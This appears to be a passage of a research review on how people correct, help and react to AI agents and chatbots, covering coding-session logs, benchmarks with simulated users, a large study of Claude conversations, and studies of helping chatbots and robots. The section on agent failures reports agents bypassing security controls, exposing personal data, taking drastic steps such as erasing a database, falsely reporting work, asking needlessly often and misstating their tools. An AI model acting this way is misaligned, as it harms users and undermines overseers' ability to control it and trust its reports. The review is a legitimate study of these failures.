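Most sessions in SWE-chat seem to end reasonably well despite all the pushback from developers. A language model rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. The average was 73.2, but this excludes abandoned sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned and scored zero, the average would be 58.6. The ratings also don't measure how a session would have ended without the developer's corrections.

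Corrections may not last beyond the session. Tang and colleagues found that when one session in a project contained a disagreement, the next one did too 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. The same kinds of problem also tended to recur. These patterns could also arise because some projects are harder and some developers more demanding.

A benchmark can hold the developer constant across agents by using a simulated user. *DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The tasks included editing images, video and 3D scenes, and a program checked the final result. In 152 of the 538 tasks, a simulated user sent further messages. Some came after the agent had declared itself finished, some interrupted it after a set number of steps, and some came only if the agent asked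 a question.

The two strongest agents, which ran on GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2.6, completed 27.6% and 25.7% of these tasks. Both did best when the user asked for a specific revision, worse when the user interrupted them, and worst when they needed to ask for missing information. Wang and colleagues suggest that interruptions are harder than revision requests because the agent has to keep track of unfinished work and change its plan, rather than make a limited edit.

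The tasks differed between these groups, so some of the gap may reflect task difficulty. The benchmark also provides little evidence about correcting real mistakes, because the researchers wrote the user's messages in advance. The simulated user moved on to the next message even if the agent had failed the previous stage, whereas a developer would have complained. Newer models may also handle interruptions better.

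If the result holds for coding, stopping an agent early prevents wasted work but gives it a harder correction to follow. Some users of SWE-chat avoid this problem by interrupting before the work starts. In about one in seven interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish its plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all its actions.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, November 2026) came closer to real corrections by simulating the users in 89 recorded sessions. Its program infers what each user wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request, then predicts what they would say after each of a new agent's turns. Replaying the user's original messages doesn't work, because an objection makes no sense if the new agent hasn't made the mistake.

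To test the simulator, they identified the actions that each real user had objected to. They then ran Claude Code with instructions to avoid those actions, and again with instructions to repeat them. They scored each run like this:

score = (share of the user's goals met) × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

If the real user sent five messages after the opening request, an agent that meets 80% of the goals scores 0.8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 1.2 when the simulated user sends three, but only 0.8 × 6 ÷ 8 = 0.6 when it sends seven.

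The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win (p = 0.001). It did better in 52 sessions and worse in 23. This suggests that developers' objections contain information an agent could use from the start. But the test probably overstates the benefit, because the other agent was instructed to make the mistakes and was not an ordinary agent. Shorter conversations also score higher, and users have fewer reasons to write when the agent avoids what annoys them.

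Kim and colleagues also replayed 58 sessions with five current models and a simulated user. Claude Opus 5.5 met 65.3% of the users' goals after an average of 6.4 messages from the simulated user, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met 65.1% after an average of 6.7. The simulated users were imperfect substitutes for the real ones. When 16 people reviewed replays of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

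Some agents may also benefit more from instructions given at the start, and others from corrections along the way. When the opening request was detailed, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored highest, mainly because they needed fewer messages. When it was brief, the two Claude models scored highest because they met more of the goals. This is weak evidence, since there were only 26 detailed and 32 brief sessions and each model was run once.

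## Recovery from trouble in 250,000 chatbot conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, held on Claude.ai between 25 April and 9 May 2026. The sample covers free and paid personal accounts but not business customers. These users are a more ordinary group than developers who choose to publish their coding sessions, most of whom know enough to tell an agent what it got wrong.

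### Labels for conversations the researchers never read

Shao and colleagues at Stanford University never saw the conversations. They wrote questions about them, and Anthropic used its analysis tool, Clio, to answer the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes this arrangement.

Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), uses a language model to read each conversation and either pick a label from a list or write a short answer to a question, such as what went wrong. Clio groups similar answers into clusters, and another model writes a title and summary for each. The Stanford team received the sizes and descriptions of 891 clusters, with counts of how often labels occurred together.

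Clio protects privacy in four ways. It tells the models to omit private details when they describe conversations and when they summarise clusters. It discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any remaining summary that contains private information. Anthropic staff then read every cluster before sharing it. These steps do not mathematically guarantee privacy, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed on a local copy of Clio that they can fail. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but reported in August 2026 that outside auditors could not identify any user.

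Because of this privacy protection, Shao and colleagues could not check the labels against the real conversations. They instead tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, labelling ten conversations by hand for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched only 56% of their labels at first, so they rewrote the questions until it matched them all. Because they had rewritten the questions to fit those ten conversations, the perfect match is weak evidence that the model would label new ones accurately. Even if it had matched all ten labels on new conversations, its true accuracy could still be about 70%.

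### Where the trouble came from

Shao and colleagues define friction as any event that slows the user's progress towards their goal. It appeared in 49.7% of the conversations. The definition includes vague requests, wrong answers, misunderstandings and long exchanges of clarifications, so the 49.7% figure is not an error rate.

The language model attributed 19.4% of this friction to the user, nearly always because the request left something out. It attributed 38.6% to Claude, mostly because Claude could not do what the user wanted (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%). It attributed the remaining 42.0% to both, typically when a user gave too little information and Claude guessed wrong.

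In one of the paper's WildChat examples, a user asked for a comic video script about "the NK", and the chatbot wrote about North Korea. The user explained that NK meant the Night King, a character in *Game of Thrones*, and the chatbot rewrote the script.

The user therefore played some part in 61.4% of the friction, and much of the help people gave was information they could have included at the start. The split is uncertain because a Claude model judged whether the user or Claude was at fault.

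### How people responded

The language model also described how each user responded to the trouble. Clio sorted the descriptions into 88 clusters, which the researchers grouped by hand into broader types of response.

Direct repair was the most common response, occurring in 49.7% of conversations with friction (coincidentally the same figure as for friction itself). The user corrects Claude or supplies what it lacks, such as by pasting in the text of a web page Claude could not open. In a WildChat example, a user explained that a meme about two men on a bus needs one man looking at a rock wall and the other at a beautiful view, and the chatbot redid the captions.

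In 22.3% of conversations with friction, users reworded the request or sent the same material in another form, such as a screenshot instead of a link. This differs only slightly from repair, since pasting in a page's text counts as repair but uploading a picture of it counts as rewording. Users restarted in only 0.8%, but that excludes anyone who opened a new chat.

Some users asked clarifying questions, such as what an unfamiliar term meant. Others left Claude to fix the problem, replying with a terse command, a vague complaint or "no preference". Some gave up and changed the subject. When Claude refused a request, a few users pressed it by claiming urgency or authority. The researchers counted this pressure as an active attempt to recover, along with repair, rewording, restarting and clarifying questions. They found such attempts in 78.7% of conversations with friction.

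### Which responses went with success

The model labelled friction productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output; unproductive if the conversation stalled or wasted effort; and mixed if both applied.

| User's response | Conversations with a productive outcome |
|---|---|
| Challenging Claude's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asking for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Correcting a factual error | 76.8% |
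| Clarifying questions and similar checks | 67.1% |
| Direct repair overall | 61.8% |

Rewording failed more often than the other kinds of response. Changing the language of a request was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and rewording after an image had disappeared from the chat was unproductive in 40.4%.

These figures are easy to misread because 81.5% is a rate of success and 19.8% is a rate of failure, with mixed outcomes in between. As many as 80% of the changes of language may have led to at least some progress, yet Illingworth (2026) wrote in the newsletter post *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* that challenging the model's reasoning "fixes them 81.5% of the time" and that rewriting the prompt does not.

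### Why the figures do not show that correcting works

People choose their response to suit the problem, and some problems are easier to solve than others. A user can challenge Claude's reasoning only if Claude has given some. Someone whose image has disappeared from the chat has nothing to correct and can only describe the image in words, which may not be enough.

Corrections could succeed more often than rewordings only because more of them concern tasks that Claude can do. Suppose, as an invented example, that both work equally well, succeeding 85% of the time when Claude can do the task and 30% of the time when it can't. If 90 of 100 corrections but only 50 of 100 rewordings concern tasks that Claude can do, corrections will succeed 79.5% of the time and rewordings 57.5%.

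The users may differ too. People who correct a factual error already know something about the subject, so they are more likely to get a good answer by any method. People who argue with a chatbot may also be more persistent than those who don't.

The labels are a further problem because the same kind of classifier judged both the user's response and the result from the same transcript. Its instructions describe productive friction as a case where the user and Claude "work through the difficulty and make progress". Challenging Claude's reasoning already sounds like this, while changing the subject is almost a failure by definition. The classifier may therefore have linked some responses to good outcomes only because the descriptions are similar.

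No one checked whether the final answers were right, either. In another WildChat example, a chatbot guessed that a song used an ARP Odyssey synthesizer, the user said it sounded more like a Minimoog, and the chatbot replied that it could be either. The paper labels this friction unproductive because the chatbot gave way without evidence. If the chatbot had agreed more confidently, the exchange might have looked productive whether or not the user was right.

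There is still good reason to think that specific corrections help. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) treats a conversation as a series of updates to the assistant's picture of what the user wants, any of which may be wrong. When the user only rejects the result, the assistant can't tell which update to change. If a chatbot suggests a flight, "Not that one" could mean the wrong day, city or price, while "I said after six" identifies the mistake. Researchers could measure how much this matters by waiting until a conversation runs into trouble, then randomly prompting some users to correct the chatbot and others to reword their request.

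### Politeness, and whether anyone comforted Claude

None of the researchers' questions measured emotional support. The closest is a politeness label, listed in the appendix. Users were blunt in 81.5% of conversations, meaning they gave terse commands with no softening words. They were neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and excessively deferential in 0.4%. A "thank you" counted as polite, but thanking a chatbot for its work is different from reassuring it after a mistake.

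The measure of attitudes to AI is no closer to this report's topic. It rates how optimistic users were about AI's effect on jobs, and it covers only the 17,004 conversations in which that subject came up. Users were moderately or highly optimistic in 63.3% of these conversations and pessimistic in 2.2%.

The paper's examples of how users responded to friction include no comforting messages. Emotion appears there mainly as a way to press Claude into doing something it had refused to do. This is weak evidence that nobody offered comfort, because the question was how users tried to recover, and a user who writes "don't worry about it" may not be trying to recover anything. Clio would also have discarded a very small cluster. Still, if people comforted Claude as readily as Li and colleagues' participants comforted their apologetic chatbot, more than 6% of conversations would probably be polite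 or deferential.

People often helped with the task even when they were blunt. Users were blunt in at least 63% of the conversations with friction, a minimum that assumes every conversation without bluntness had friction. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those conversations, so in at least 41% they were both blunt and actively trying to recover.

### Failures by agents that act

The Stanford sample excludes Claude Code and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's products for delegating whole tasks. A chatbot user can usually see the entire answer, but an agent may change files or send messages while nobody is watching. Pushback was common in the coding sessions Baumann and colleagues collected, but such logs contain only the failures users noticed and wrote about.

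Mittal and colleagues' survey of 73 people, published in October 2026, covers more of what the logs don't include. Each participant read about five short scenarios based on real Reddit posts, each showing a different one of the 23 kinds of failure. They rated from 1 to 5 how serious each failure was, how easy it was to notice and how likely they would be to delegate similar tasks again. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind.

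Five kinds differed reliably from the rest in seriousness:

| Failure | Example from the scenarios | Seriousness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a security control | Gave itself permission to change a read-only file, then overwrote it | 4.24 |
| Exposing information | Included a stranger's name, address and phone number in a scanned contract | 4.14 |
| Stopping too early | Declared an app finished when core features were missing | 2.35 |
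| Asking too often | Kept presenting plans for approval instead of making the edits | 1.93 |
| Misstating its own tools | Said it couldn't create calendar events, then created one | 1.83 |

The failures that people rated as serious and expected to be hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking drastic steps without asking, giving sub-agents too much power, and reporting work the agent had not done.

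Participants had most often experienced failures that are visible in an agent's reply. Of the 17 people who rated each of these failures, 15 had encountered an agent that agreed with them against the evidence, and 13 had encountered one that was overconfident. Five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and one of 14 had known one to expose information. Serious failures may be rarer, but some participants may have experienced them without finding out.

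### What people would do, and whether they would delegate again

The remedies people described depended on the failure. After an agent overstepped its authority, they tended to restrict its tools or make it ask permission. After an agent gave a false report or used a trick that only made the work look successful, they tended to check its work by hand. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions, while people who had experienced one were more likely to change their instructions or check the agent's work more.

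After most failures, people were still at least somewhat willing to delegate to an agent again. The user who threw out an agent's changes and redid the fix by hand was "somewhat likely" to do so, but now reviewed every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Another user, who had stopped an agent from building far more than the task needed, was "extremely likely" to delegate again. The clear exception was when an agent got around a security control, after which the average willingness to delegate again was 2.14.

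People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice and were more willing to delegate again, by 0.87 points. Mittal and colleagues suggest that a risk seems greater to people who read about it than to people who have lived through it. The survey's design could also explain the differences. It recruited frequent users of agents, so people who gave up on agents after a terrible experience were unlikely to be included. People with experience also rated their own most recent incident, while the others imagined one after reading a scenario. Some scenarios were alarming, such as one in which an agent erased a company's entire live database.

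An agent can also leave people unhappy without making a mistake in the work. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), students used a general-purpose agent for five tasks. They mostly rated the results as successful, averaging at least 4.30 for four of the tasks, but some regretted that the agent had acted without permission. The regret was strongest for a task involving email. Even students who had explicitly asked for the action expected to approve the final step themselves. Correcting the agent afterwards would not have given them that chance, since there was no error to fix and the agent had already acted.

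## What helping an agent does for the helper

Most of the people in the studies so far helped an agent because they wanted the task done, but helping may also have affected them. People often feel better after helping somebody and often learn a subject by teaching it. Several teams have tested whether this also happens when people help a machine.

### Advice for an app that did not exist

In *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) asked people online to test a new chat interface and analysed data from 295 of them. A chatbot called Chati greeted the participants, and an automated system gave them a questionnaire about their use of technology. Chati then told 259 of them that it was developing a messaging app and wanted their advice. It asked five questions, such as which features they missed in the app they used most. The other 36 went straight to the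 final survey.

Chati had made no mistake, so participants had nothing to correct or forgive. It wasn't really building an app, either. The researchers chose that story because almost anyone can give an opinion on messaging apps.

The eight versions of the request came from self-determination theory, which holds that well-being depends on feeling connected to others, feeling capable and acting by choice. The researchers varied whether Chati met each of these needs:

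- **Connection:** Half of the helpers first chatted with Chati for five minutes about music and films. Chati shared some of their tastes and disagreed with others. The remaining participants filled in another questionnaire for the same five minutes.
- **Competence:** Chati told half of the helpers why it needed people like them, why it was asking each question and how it might use their answers. It only thanked the others.
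- **Choice:** Chati told half of the helpers that they could skip the task and that it would support their decision. It told the others that it needed their help.

Participants noticed these differences. For example, those who could refuse rated their freedom to choose at 6.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.68 for the others.

Participants rated their positive feelings, negative feelings, self-esteem and loneliness from 1 to 7, before the first questionnaire and again at the end. The loneliness scale had three statements, such as "I feel that I lack companionship". The researchers subtracted each person's first score from their last.

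Loneliness fell by 0.47 points among helpers and by 0.16 among people Chati hadn't asked for help, a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations when calculated from the paper's averages. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for this difference, but its test statistic implies a value nearer 0.10 unless most people's scores did not change. Helping had no significant overall effect on the other three measures.

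The next table compares helpers whose need Chati met with helpers whose need it didn't. The effect sizes are again rough calculations in standard deviations, and a positive figure means that meeting the need was better for the helper.

| Need | Loneliness: met | Loneliness: not met | Effect size | Positive feelings: met | Positive feelings: not met | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | −0.63 | −0.32 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.18 | 0.47 |
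| Choice | −0.62 | −0.32 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Connection | −0.41 | −0.53 | −0.14 | −0.09 | 0.08 | −0.22 |

The effects of competence and choice were all statistically significant, and choice also raised self-esteem slightly. Helpers who lacked either competence or choice were not reliably better off than people who had given no help.

Positive feelings fell by 0.33 points among the people Chati didn't ask for help, who had done little except answer questionnaires. Much of the apparent improvement in mood from helping may therefore be relief from boredom.

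The benefit of choice is also uncertain because the researchers dropped 93 people who declined to help. Presumably most of them were in the groups that Chati had told they could refuse. If all of them were, about four in ten people in those groups refused, and the study compared volunteers with a mixture of willing and reluctant people. The volunteers might have felt better even if Chati had not offered them a choice.

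### Why a friendly chat did not help

According to the paper's abstract, positive feelings increased when Chati did not meet the need for connection. This is true in comparison with people who gave no help (p < 0.01). Helpers who had skipped the friendly chat also had slightly more positive feelings than helpers who had taken part in it, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13 in the text and 0.4 in a table).

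The evidence that the three needs interact is stronger (p < 0.05). Among people who skipped the chat, positive feelings rose more when Chati gave them a choice and showed them that their advice was useful, while among people who chatted, positive feelings fell more when Chati did neither.

Zhu and colleagues explain this with expectancy violation theory, which holds that people judge an outcome partly by whether it is better or worse than they expected. Someone who has just agreed with Chati about music may expect considerate treatment and be disappointed by a flat demand for help. Someone who expects little from a chatbot may be pleasantly surprised when it explains itself and offers a choice. NUS Computing's *Helping AI Helps Us Too* (2025), an article from the researchers' university, suggests that participants may also have found the friendliness fake, in lines such as "Huge fan here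 too!" about Taylor Swift.

The timing of the surveys might also explain the result. Participants filled in the "before" survey after the chat, when the groups' positive feelings already differed (p < 0.001). If the chat had cheered people up, their mood had less room to rise. The researchers adjusted for starting mood, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The helpers also had a longer conversation than the people Chati didn't ask for help, and conversation alone may relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, because people felt heard. A better comparison group would have talked with Chati for just as long without helping it.

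The whole session took 15 to 20 minutes, so the experiment can't show how long any benefit lasts. Other chatbot research gives some reason to doubt that it would last. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using a chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with a control group.

### Children who taught a robot

Teaching may have more lasting benefits for the helper than a better mood. In 2009, Fumihide Tanaka and Takeshi Kimura proposed the "care-receiving robot", which knows less than children do so that they will teach it. Tanaka, a roboticist at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, told CNN in 2018 that such a robot was more like a younger sibling than a tutor.

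*Education Support Using a Care-Receiving Robot for Children* (Tanaka, 2015) describes an early test at an English school. During lessons on verbs, preschool children met a robot that was slow to learn them. They started teaching it and learned the verbs significantly better themselves. But *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* points out that the children in the comparison condition moved on without practising the words. Extra practice alone could therefore explain the result.

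Matsuzoe and Tanaka (2013), in *Educational Support on Learning English Words for a Group of Children*, made a fairer comparison by putting a robot that made mistakes in the same room as one that didn't. Fifteen kindergarten children aged five and six took part in groups of seven or eight on four days. A child held up a picture of an animal, and the robot acted it out. One robot always chose the right gesture. The other chose a wrong one until a child moved the robot's arms into the right positions. It then performed the gesture correctly once and forgot it.

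Each robot had its own set of three English animal words. Before and after every session, the children heard each word and picked the matching picture from eight cards. For the words belonging to the robot that made mistakes, scores rose significantly during the session on day 1 (p < 0.01) and day 3 (p < 0.05), and the rise on day 2 was nearly significant (p = 0.0625). For the other robot's words, scores rose significantly only between the end of day 1 and the start of day 2. Matsuzoe and Tanaka think the children may have heard the easier words elsewhere.

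The study is small, with complete data from only 12 children. The children could play with whichever robot they liked, so they may have spent more time on one robot's words than on the other's. The researchers acknowledge this and report no direct comparison of the two robots' words.

### Newer tests of learning by teaching

Tarakli, Vinanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Robots and Children that Learn Together*, compared teaching with practice. They had 58 pupils at a UK primary school either teach French to a small robot or practise alone on a tablet. The robot began by guessing from three answers on a screen. The child then pressed a button to mark the guess right (+1) or wrong (−1), and the robot updated the value it gave to that answer:

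new value = old value + learning rate × (feedback − old value)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and an answer's value starts at 0. Pressing "right" once raises the value to 0.5, and pressing it again raises it to 0.75. If the first press had been "wrong", the value would have dropped to −0.5. The robot comes to prefer the answers with the highest values, so it learns whatever the child rewards, including errors.

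Children who taught the robot retained more than children who practised alone. The advantage was larger for a grammar task than for the names of body parts. In the grammar task, the robot sorted French articles into masculine, feminine and plural. Children who knew least at the start gained most from teaching.

An earlier study, *Children's learning-by-teaching with a social robot versus a younger child*, suggested the opposite about weaker pupils. It reported that correcting a robot's reading benefited strong readers but distracted weak ones. The amount of support may explain the difference. Tarakli and colleagues' pupils could press a button for a hint, and they went over the right answer with the robot after it made a mistake. A child could therefore teach French without already knowing much of it, whereas a weak reader may struggle to notice that a robot has misread a word.

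Children may also need to see that their teaching works. *Comparing a Robot Tutee to a Human Tutee in a Learning-By-Teaching Scenario* describes an experiment in which children's handwriting improved significantly only if the robot's writing improved between sessions. This resembles Zhu and colleagues' finding that people benefited more when Chati told them how it would use their advice. But the animal-gesture robot forgot every correction, and the children who corrected it still seemed to learn over four days.

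In the French lessons, the other children had only a tablet, so the effect of teaching can't be separated from the effect of having a robot. *Exploring child engagement in a multi-robot tutor-peer learning scenario* warns that many studies of this kind are short, so novelty may account for some of the children's interest. It adds that teaching a robot is more demanding than practising, because the child has to explain the material and watch what the robot does.

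### A chatbot that confessed its mistakes

In *Caring for Vincent*, Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) tested whether comforting a chatbot makes people kinder to themselves. For two weeks, 67 people, mostly students, talked daily with a chatbot called Vincent on Facebook Messenger. One version of Vincent looked after the user by suggesting self-compassion exercises. The other asked the user for support after making mistakes. For example, it forgot to pay for its server, then admitted that it had lied about the reason and was running out of money.

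Participants rated their self-compassion on a 5-point scale before and after the two weeks. The average rose from 3.14 to 3.26 among people who looked after Vincent (p = 0.029, d = 0.2) and from 3.14 to 3.18 among people Vincent looked after (p = 0.286, d = 0.07). Both effects were small, where d is the change measured in standard deviations.

Lee and colleagues conclude that caring for the chatbot, Vincent, worked better, but the improvements in the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.449). The researchers also used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06 for the people who cared for Vincent.

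People who started with low self-compassion improved more, by 0.57 standard deviations across both versions. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since extreme scores tend to be less extreme the second time. Lee and colleagues argue against this, saying that high scorers did not get worse, but the sign of the paper's test statistic implies that they did fall slightly.

Practical advice was the most common reply to the Vincent that needed help. Some users thought about the problem from a chatbot's point of view and advised it to "hack into the folder" that it could not open. A few replies were less kind ("you've been pretty dumb!").

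Caring for Vincent also worried some people. One participant took a joke about clearing Vincent's server to mean that Vincent would die, and got no answer when they warned it. Afterwards they commented, "You can't go making people worried about a freaking chatbot."

### Robots designed to need help

The Japanese researcher Michio Okada uses the term "weak robot" for a machine whose limitations invite people to help it. *Choreographing Trash Cans* (2025) describes his best-known example, a robotic bin that encourages people to pick up rubbish for it. Another, iBones, struggles to hand out packets of tissues until somebody helps.

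According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers had observed that people seemed happy to help these robots, but had not tested why, or whether helping improved their well-being. Zhu and colleagues' own experiment provides some support for having agents ask people for help, but less for designing agents to be weak, because Chati was not incompetent and even a very capable designer needs to ask users what they want.

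In teaching experiments, children seem to learn from a robot that makes mistakes. Rohlfing, Altvater-Mackensen and colleagues (2022), in *Social/dialogical roles of social robots in supporting children's learning*, say that such a robot should understand the child's corrections and improve in proportion to them, but never become better than the child.

Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent that pretends to need help could damage people's trust and well-being, although their own experiment relied on such a pretence. They propose "Reciprocal AI", in which an agent asks for help only with things it can't do well. They also advise against deliberately weakening an agent where the result matters, as in medical decisions. Even genuine requests may have a drawback, because earlier research they cite found that people who corrected an image-recognition system came to think it less accurate.

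### Companions that keep failing

AI companions are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, and their failures are usually real rather than staged by researchers. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified their own companions, adding features such as long-term memory and the ability to send messages unprompted. Nine described the agent as a romantic partner, and six had never programmed before. The researchers recruited all ten through one social media platform and did not verify what they said, so the interviews show how a few committed users responded but not how common each response is.

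One woman felt hurt when her AI companion forgot or misunderstood her, even though she knew the cause was technical. She told it she was hurt, then discussed with it how to change the system to prevent the problem, and she generally felt that their closeness recovered. Another woman said that unresolved bugs affected her mood a little but not the relationship. People may help a companion for different reasons than Li and colleagues' participants, who had known their chatbot for minutes, had for helping theirs.

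Some users responded by limiting what the agent could do. One companion changed files on its user's computer and broke its own messaging connection, so she restricted it to reading files. Another revealed its user's occupation in a forum post. She had it delete and revise the post, and it generally consulted her after that. Unlike the restriction on files, this habit apparently depended on the companion's cooperation.

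Other users gave up. One woman's companion kept choosing the wrong tools even after she corrected it. She changed its instructions and gave it fewer tools, but did not find the cause. "After it happened so many times, I no longer had that patience," she said, and she moved much of her conversation to a different model. Another woman fixed bugs in the code and lowered her expectations, but her companion no longer acted like the personality she had known. She was disappointed and put it aside for a time.

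People who keep helping an agent may be harmed by it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) summarises research on Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, in which emotionally dependent users often felt that they had to attend to its needs and emotions, sometimes to the detriment of their mental health. Zhu and colleagues found that people gained less from helping when they had no choice, so a companion that seems to need constant care could make helping feel like an obligation instead of a pleasure.

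A helper's idea of a good result may differ from an engineer's. Feng and colleagues interviewed a woman who connected her AI companion to email so that it could write to pen pals without her. The setup was exhausting and the companion used the connection only a few times, but she did not regret the effort.
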